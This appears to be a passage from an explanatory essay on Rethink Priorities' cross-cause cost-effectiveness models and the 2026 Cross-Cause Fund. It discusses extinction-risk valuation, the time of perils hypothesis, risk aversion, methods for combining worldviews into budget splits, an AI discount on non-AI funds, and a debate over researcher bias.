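A longer time horizon raises the estimated value of preventing extinction but not of bednets or hen welfare work, because the CCM gives them no comparable long-run benefits. Those benefits could be large. In a rough calculation quoted by one commenter, Carl Shulman imagined saving a child 10,000 years ago, when there were about 7 million people. The child's 20 extra years of life might have brought later progress forward by 1/500,000 of a year. With 7 billion people alive, that is worth 14,000 years of life, or 700 times the direct benefit.

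Another commenter objected that speeding everything up slightly does little for the long-term future compared with preventing extinction. Still, leaving such effects out makes the comparison lopsided. The critic who spoke of a factor of 10^20 agreed that the true gap was much smaller, mostly because present-day work has long-run effects too. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use standard population models to challenge the view that anyone who cares equally about every generation must put preventing extinction first.

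### The time of perils

Preventing extinction this century is worth a vast amount only if humanity would then survive for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that people who believe extinction risk is high have less reason to expect such a long future, since a species that faces high risk in every century won't last long.

Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries of life on average, including this one. A project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, so it is worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries. If the risk is only 1% a century, survival brings 100 centuries on average, but the same proportional cut adds just 0.1 percentage points, so it is also worth 0.1 centuries. When population and the risk in later centuries stay constant, even removing all of this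 century's risk is worth only one century of life.

The result is very different if humanity is living through a time of perils, in which risk is unusually high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) examines this hypothesis as part of CURVE, a series of studies that Rethink Priorities published around the launch of the CCM. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, surviving this century brings 10,000 more on average, and the same project is worth 200 centuries. Faster growth widens the gap. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on the series, Clatterbuck (2024) reports that Arvo Muñoz Morán compared futures with different paths of risk and growth, and that a time of perils followed by cubic growth was worth 110 million times as much as a future in which both stayed constant.

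Proponents of the time of perils hypothesis expect risk to fall once technology matures, or once people have spread so far through space that no single disaster can reach them all. In the discussion of the CCM, one proponent estimated the value of surviving as equivalent to 10^70 happy lives. A sceptic replied that if the population stayed at today's size, this would require a risk of about 10^-60 per century, and that people tend to give similar probabilities to futures of 10^50 and 10^70 lives because they can't intuitively grasp such numbers. If probability falls as a power law of the number of lives, the 10^70 future could be 10^40 times less likely than the 10^50 one.

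The believer answered that most of the expected value comes from futures with extremely low risk, even if those futures are unlikely. Another commenter added that if most of the danger falls in the next few centuries, it should be comparatively easy to reduce. The sceptic accepted that the future could be astronomically valuable, but doubted that anyone could make the best futures much more likely. When researchers can measure a project's effects accurately, those effects seem to fade.

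Thorstad's argument is strong against anyone who assumes a long future while insisting that risk is high, but weaker against a donor who maximizes expected value and has some credence in the time of perils. At 1% credence, the project in the example is worth about 2.1 centuries, 21 times as much as under constant risk. The sceptic's last point is harder to answer because it concerns what a donation can change, which doesn't depend on how big the future is.

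### Counting only the next few generations

In a study for the CURVE series, Laura Duffy counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years and assumed that population and quality of life would stay about the same as today. She tested 12 sets of assumptions about a $100 million project to reduce existential risk. In the most cautious set, the project had a 20% chance of having any effect and a 55% chance that any effect would be good. The table shows four of the 12 cases alongside nets and cage-free campaigns. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

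| Project | Expected cut in risk per $1 billion | DALY equivalents per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, most cautious case | 0.2 basis points | 13 |
| Malaria nets | – | 19 |
| Cage-free campaign, low hen weights | – | 73 |
| Existential risk, middling case | 1.5 basis points | 200 |
| Existential risk, optimistic case | 7.2 basis points | 844 |
| Cage-free campaign, weights near Rethink Priorities' | – | 1,132 |
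| Existential risk, most extreme case | 567 basis points | 67,125 |

Existential risk work is therefore ten times as cost-effective as the nets if $1 billion reduces the risk by about 1.5 basis points. According to Clatterbuck, researchers in the field typically expect an effective project to reduce it by 0.1 to 10 basis points, so a project could fall short of that threshold or exceed it. Cage-free campaigns beat existential risk work in every case that Duffy considered plausible, unless hens count for only 1% to 4% as much as humans. This comparison is generous to existential risk work, because Duffy assumed that each project did more good than harm in expectation and that any backfire would be smaller than a success.

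Some economists and philosophers reach a more favourable view of AI safety without counting distant generations. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) also argues that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on concern for the far future. These are good arguments for government spending, but donors need programmes to do much more good per dollar. If nets save a life for $4,000, a safety programme that saves one for $10 million could pass the government's test but do only 1/2,500 as much good per dollar as the nets.

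### Three kinds of risk aversion

In another study, Duffy asked what happens if donors don't simply maximize expected value. She separated three attitudes that people often lump together as risk aversion. Some donors want above all to avoid the worst states of the world, such as human extinction or immense animal suffering. Others want their own money to make a difference, and dislike achieving nothing or doing harm. Still others distrust any gamble whose probabilities are unknown, which is called ambiguity aversion.

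Donors who are averse to the risk of making no difference discount long shots heavily. Duffy based the CCM's moderate setting partly on a Twitter poll. About a third of the risk-averse respondents would give up saving ten people for certain only if the chance of saving 1,000 was above 5%, whereas a donor who maximizes expected value would accept anything above 1%. One simple rule that matches this choice raises each probability of success to the power of 1.54, which turns 5% into about 1%. The rule counts a 90% chance as 85%, so a reliable charity loses little value. It counts a one-in-a-million chance as one in 1.7 billion, which cuts the value of such a project by more than 99.9%.

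In Duffy's fuller models, projects with a 45% chance of backfiring if they had any effect were worse than doing nothing, even for donors with only a slight risk aversion of this kind. Projects with a 90% chance of a good effect remained better than doing nothing when this aversion was small to moderate. For the AI megaproject, the user who got an average of 154 DALYs per $1,000 found values as low as −56 under the CCM's risk-averse settings.

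These results apply to donors who give a project credit only if it prevents a disaster. One reader objected that nobody could know whether a donation had done that. Duffy also modelled donors who value lowering the probability itself but dislike being unsure how much they have lowered it. For them, the more dependable projects kept most of their value, while those likely to do nothing or backfire still fared badly.

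Donors who most want to avoid the worst outcomes have more reason to fund existential risk work, but Clatterbuck argues that they should also be especially wary of projects that could backfire, since a backfire makes the worst outcome more likely. She adds that the worst outcome may be a long and miserable future, for example under an AI dictatorship or with factory farming on a larger scale, which preventing extinction would not rule out. In a ranking of AI projects that she calls speculative, governance work and safety testing look fairly safe under all three attitudes, a pause in AI development is riskier because less scrupulous developers might get ahead, and building new AI agents looks bad.

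Animal welfare did better than Clatterbuck had expected. Cage-free campaigns did well under all three attitudes because they are likely to work and help very large numbers of animals. The case for shrimp projects was less secure, since a donor who is anxious to make a difference has to allow for a good chance that shrimp feel nothing.

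## How the 2026 model turns disagreement into a division of money

A donor who has $1,000 and trusts one set of assumptions needs only a ranking. The gift is too small to exhaust the best project, so all of it should go there. If the donor has $200 million, the best project may run out of good uses for money while much of it is still unspent. A donor who is torn between sets of assumptions may have one ranking with hen welfare at the top and another with AI safety at the top, and can't work out from either how to divide the money.

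### One cause or several

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, set out a policy of putting substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, which it called worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of values and beliefs that favours some causes over others. The funder reasoned that returns fall as more money goes to one area, and that working in several areas lets it change course as it learns. Some effective altruists instead argue that one cause is clearly best and should get everything.

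Rethink Priorities also favours spreading money across causes. It argues that backing only one requires extremely high confidence in one's views about moral weights, risk and the effects of one's actions.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify splitting money between causes. Suppose a donor thinks a dollar spent on hen welfare is equally likely to be worth 100 units or nothing, while a dollar spent on bed nets is worth 20 either way. The hen spending is worth 50 per dollar on average, so a donor who goes by the average gives it everything. Splitting the money equally would produce an average of only 35 per dollar. To justify a split, the donor needs falling returns, an aversion to risk, or a reason not to settle moral disagreements by averaging.

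Rethink Priorities first built tools for this choice in 2024. *An Introduction to the CRAFT Sequence* (Fischer, 2024) contrasts them with the CCM, which helps rank projects. The Portfolio Builder divides a budget based on how fast returns fall and the donor's attitude to risk. The Moral Parliament treats moral theories as parties, with seats in proportion to the donor's credence in each, and offers several rules for reaching a joint decision. Rethink Priorities declined then to say how the seats should be allocated, but it had to decide for the Cross-Cause Fund because the fund spends real money.

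### Scoring a fund

The Cross-Cause Fund passes donations on to eight other funds. Two work on global health (GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund), three on animal welfare, and one each on biosecurity, nuclear weapons and AI. Anyone can use the Donor Compass, an online quiz with four main questions and an advanced mode, to run a version of the same model with their own assumptions.

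The model first simulates what each fund achieves in its own units, such as years of human life saved or years of chicken suffering averted. It sorts the effects into six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away. It applies moral weights only after these steps, so a user can change the weights without rerunning the simulations.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* goes through the next steps with data from March 2026. For each type of effect, the calculation is:

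score = moral weight × sum over all periods of (effect in the period × discount factor for the period)

The example starts with a worldview that counts only humans, values future generations and is risk-neutral. It gives a year of life a moral weight of 1. GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 life-years in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the following decade and 65 in the rest of the century. The discount factors for those periods are 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, so the score is 11,706 + 864.5 + 276.25 + 45.5, or about 12,892 (the published figure is 12,895). Adding the scores for reduced illness and higher incomes brings the fund's total to 20,024.

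The biosecurity fund, Sentinel Bio, scores 1.12 × 10^31. Its effects more than 500 years away are on the order of 10^32 life-years, and this worldview discounts them by only 90%. For the fund to score the same as GiveWell, the discount factor for that period would have to be about 2 × 10^-28. Under a risk-neutral worldview, the far future therefore determines the whole result unless it is ignored entirely.

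The Cross-Cause Fund avoids an all-or-nothing choice by using many worldviews. In May it used 14, and five of them, with a combined credence of 30%, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Under the others, the size of the future depends largely on the time of perils hypothesis. Duffy acknowledged this as a weakness, since risk might never fall as the model assumes.

### Ignoring the best outcomes

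Some worldviews discount the most optimistic simulations. The upside-sceptical profile gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, after which the weight falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th. This has a very large effect on the March scores.

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (Sentinel Bio) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
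| Nuclear weapons (Longview) | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| AI (Longview) | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

A project can get a negative score even when its most likely outcome is no effect, though Rethink Priorities explains the negative scores by saying that the most likely outcome is slightly harmful. Suppose that in 1,000 simulations a project prevents a disaster 20 times, causes an equally large one five times and otherwise does nothing. All 20 successes fall in the top 2.5% of outcomes, where the sceptical weights reduce their combined value to less than that of one success. The five failures still count in full, so the score is negative. It would be positive if the profile shrank the worst outcomes in the same way.

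This asymmetry makes sense for a donor who especially wants to avoid doing harm. It is harder to defend for a donor who only distrusts improbable results, since a simulated catastrophe can be as improbable as a simulated rescue. Rethink Priorities says the 2.5% threshold is a judgment call and that a different one would have changed the results.

The AI fund's figures are especially fragile. Its sceptical score is negative and about 25 times the size of its risk-neutral score. The risk-neutral score is therefore a small difference between large benefits and nearly equal harms. If the benefits that the sceptical profile removes were only about 4% smaller, the AI fund would score below zero even for a risk-neutral donor. The biosecurity fund's equivalent benefits would have to be about 96% smaller for its score to fall below zero.

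### Combining the worldviews

Suppose a donor has $10 million to give, and has 20% credence in the risk-neutral worldview and 80% in the upside-sceptical one. A simple approach is to divide the money in proportion to the credences and give each worldview's share to the fund that scores highest under it. GiveWell then gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million.

Another approach, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, takes a weighted average of each fund's scores and gives all the money to the fund with the highest average. Sentinel Bio's average is 0.2 × 1.12 × 10^31 − 0.8 × 5.18 × 10^29, or about 1.8 × 10^30. GiveWell's is about 19,800, so Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million.

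The walkthrough concludes that the 80% credence in the sceptical view makes no practical difference. A high enough credence would, because that view gives the catastrophic-risk funds astronomically large negative scores. If *p* is the credence in the risk-neutral view, Sentinel Bio's average score is positive when *p* × 1.12 × 10^31 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 5.18 × 10^29, or when *p* is above about 4.4%. GiveWell therefore gets all the money when *p* is 4% and none when it is 5%. The AI fund's average is positive only when *p* is above 96%, and it is always lower than Sentinel Bio's because Sentinel Bio scores higher under both views.

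Dividing money by credence avoids such jumps. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant write in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no existing theory of moral uncertainty supported it. The paper develops a bargaining theory that does.

However, this method can ignore how much good is at stake. In another of the walkthrough's examples, 45% of the credence goes to a worldview focused on future humans, 40% to one focused on animals and 15% to one that favours GiveWell. The method gives catastrophic risks, animals and global health the same shares of a $100 million budget. If cage-free campaigns became ten times as cost-effective, animals would still get 40%.

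Nash bargaining looks for a compromise between worldviews by choosing the division of money that maximizes the product of their gains, measured against what would happen without an agreement. Each gain is raised to the power of the worldview's credence, so worldviews with more credence get more weight. Suppose two worldviews, with 80% and 20% credence, each value only their own favourite fund. If a share *x* goes to the 80% view's favourite, the method maximizes *x*^0.8 × (1 − *x*)^0.2, which gives *x* = 0.8. Multiplying one worldview's scores by 10^31 doesn't change this, because it multiplies the product by the same factor for every division.

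The outcome can be very different when one worldview's favourite is harmful according to the other, and the fallback if they fail to agree can then matter as much as the choice of method. Under the sceptical scores in the table, giving even a minute share to Sentinel Bio does more harm than GiveWell does good. If the fallback is that nobody spends anything, any division that gives biosecurity a noticeable share is worse than the fallback on the sceptical view, so practically all the money goes to GiveWell. If the fallback is to divide the money by credence, the 80–20 split remains.

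Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argues that these methods "profoundly disagree" about what to do even when beliefs and facts are the same. Its model therefore runs several methods, gives each a credence and averages the resulting budgets. For example, with 20% credence in averaging scores and 80% in dividing by credence, Sentinel Bio's share of the $10 million would be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20%, or 36%. This is a reasonable compromise, but averaging the budgets is itself a way of dividing money by credence, so someone who believes in averaging scores could object to it for the same reasons.

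### Falling returns

The model allocates money in small increments and lowers a fund's score after each increment it receives. The walkthrough divides $100 million in steps of $10 million under the risk-neutral worldview. Sentinel Bio gets the first $10 million. The nuclear fund's score starts less than 1% lower, so it gets the second. The two funds finish with $60 million and $40 million. The AI fund gets nothing because its score starts at a tenth of theirs.

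The actual fund uses steps of $2 million and assumes a total budget of $200 million. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* explains that small donors to the fund become part of a "megadonor" that takes such large-scale effects into account. However, the fund's first distribution was a little over $700,000, less than half of one step. An amount that small is very unlikely to exhaust any recipient's best opportunities. The case for dividing it according to the $200 million plan therefore rests on moral compromise, or on the expectation that much more money will follow.

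### Changes between May and November

Rethink Priorities has revised the model since the launch. By November it had split several inputs that had combined different kinds of doubt.

| Input | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of combining worldviews | Up to nine | Six |
| Effects in each future period | One discount factor | Separate wash-out and cluelessness factors |
| Effects of advanced AI | One discount for all non-AI funds | A multiplier for each fund |
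| Animals | One moral weight per type of animal | A probability of moral status, and a weight if the animal has it |

Wash-out means that a project's effects may fade, or that the future may be smaller than the model assumes. A donor who expects half of a project's effects to fade within a century might set the wash-out factor at 0.5. Cluelessness means that nobody can say whether the effects are good or bad overall. A donor who thinks this is true of effects a century ahead would set the cluelessness factor at zero.

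The change for animals matters to donors who dislike risk. A chicken with a 50% chance of feeling pain as a human does has the same expected moral weight, 0.5, as one that certainly feels half as much. But money spent helping the first chicken may achieve nothing. The May version could not represent this difference.

Duty-based ethics remains difficult to represent because the model needs a single score for each fund, and a score allows enough small benefits to outweigh any harm. If a worldview counts a harm 1,000 times as heavily as an equal benefit, 1,001 such benefits still justify the harm. Someone who believes it is wrong to harm one person for the sake of others would refuse no matter how many people benefited. Rethink Priorities accepts this limitation and describes its non-consequentialist worldviews as proxies for what such theories would recommend, not as models of the reasoning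 behind them.

One reader noted that the May settings gave 60% credence to consequentialism, the family of theories in which only an action's results make it right or wrong, and said their own credence was far lower. They preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory, in which people have several basic duties and must weigh them case by case, but the model did not include a worldview based on it.

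### Where the money goes, and the AI discount

In the comments on Rethink Priorities' launch announcement, a sceptical reader put the animal welfare share at 46%. Another commenter wrote that animals got 2.5 times as much as human welfare, and that AI risk got twice as much as human welfare. Together, these figures imply about 18% for global health and 36% for what the commenter called AI risk, which almost certainly covers all three catastrophic-risk funds, since the shares then add up to 100%. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution followed the split recommended at the time. If that split was still close to the May one, animal funds received a little over $320,000.

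Rethink Priorities says animals get a large share because there are so many of them, helping each one costs little, and the effects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. Other causes still get some of the money because some worldviews give great weight to future people or little weight to animals, and because global health funds can put more money to good use.

The reader who mentioned the 46% doubted that so much should go to ordinary animal projects when AI may soon transform the world. Davis replied that the model already cut the scores of all non-AI funds by 40% to account for a possible AI catastrophe and for changes that could make today's work pointless. He chose that number using his own judgment, after informally asking several people who work on AI or cause prioritization, including some at AI companies. He called it an approximation and hoped to replace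 it with something better, perhaps a formal survey.

According to Davis, raising the discount to 90% would send little extra money to AI and reduce the total for catastrophic risks, probably because biosecurity and nuclear work are discounted too. The March scores help explain this, although they are not the launch data. A 90% cut lowers GiveWell's upside-sceptical score from 19,796 to about 1,980, still far above the AI fund's huge negative score. Under the risk-neutral worldview, it lowers the biosecurity fund's score to 1.12 × 10^30, still just above the AI fund's 1.10 × 10^30.

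The exact percentage may therefore matter less than the decision to apply it to every fund equally. AI is less likely to disrupt a programme that produces its benefits within two years than one that takes fifteen, and protective equipment against pandemics could become more valuable if AI makes biological attacks easier. Davis suggested that biosecurity and nuclear work might need their own discounts. The multipliers in the November version allow separate discounts, and they can also exceed 1. One possible reason to raise a fund's multiplier is that AI could make monitoring farm conditions much cheaper.

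### The dispute over bias

In May, Nick Laing raised a different concern, about the researchers' backgrounds. He had asked Claude, an AI model, to rank the interests and past work of the researchers listed on the organisation's website. By his account, half had been strong advocates for animal welfare, two had been deeply involved in the Moral Weight Project, and none had a special interest in global health. He thought this mattered because the 2026 model requires subjective decisions at perhaps hundreds of points. He also praised the quality of the work and believes that effective altruists should spend far more on animals than they do now.

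Davis answered that every effective altruist organisation, including his own, is biased on this question, and that his organisation publishes its assumptions for this reason. He said Laing had listed the wrong people. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had started out in global health research, and Davis himself had founded a global health charity as well as managing an animal welfare fund. He had heard complaints of bias from supporters of all three areas. He said that if the animal weights were too high, critics should identify the numbers they disputed.

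Laing's mistake about the list was understandable. He had used the Worldview Investigations Team's page, and Rethink Priorities says the project team comes mostly from that team and one other group. Rethink Priorities has also received grants from the EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Navigation Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which together run five of the eight recipient funds. It discloses these grants and says it assesses the funds independently.

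Laing replied that economists can compare Joseph Stiglitz with Milton Friedman, but that nobody else is building models like this one, so the balance of the team matters more. Davis agreed that he would like to see rival models.

A default can favour one side without anyone intending it. In May, for example, the lowest answer about animals in the Donor Compass quiz was "Only humans matter", and the next lowest valued shrimp at 0.1% as much as humans. People who give shrimp some weight but far less than that, as Laing and Grilo do, had no answer to choose. Davis said the quiz was deliberately simplified and pointed such users to the advanced mode.

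Davis is right that bias can affect the result only through particular choices, and his organisation has published many of them. But critics can't tell which of hundreds of choices are worth disputing unless they know how much each one affects the allocation. Rethink Priorities reports that views on animal weights, risk and cluelessness matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness, and that small changes in invertebrate weights can substantially shift the share of money going to animals. Its researchers said in May that a detailed sensitivity analysis would be out soon, but they were still preparing it in November.
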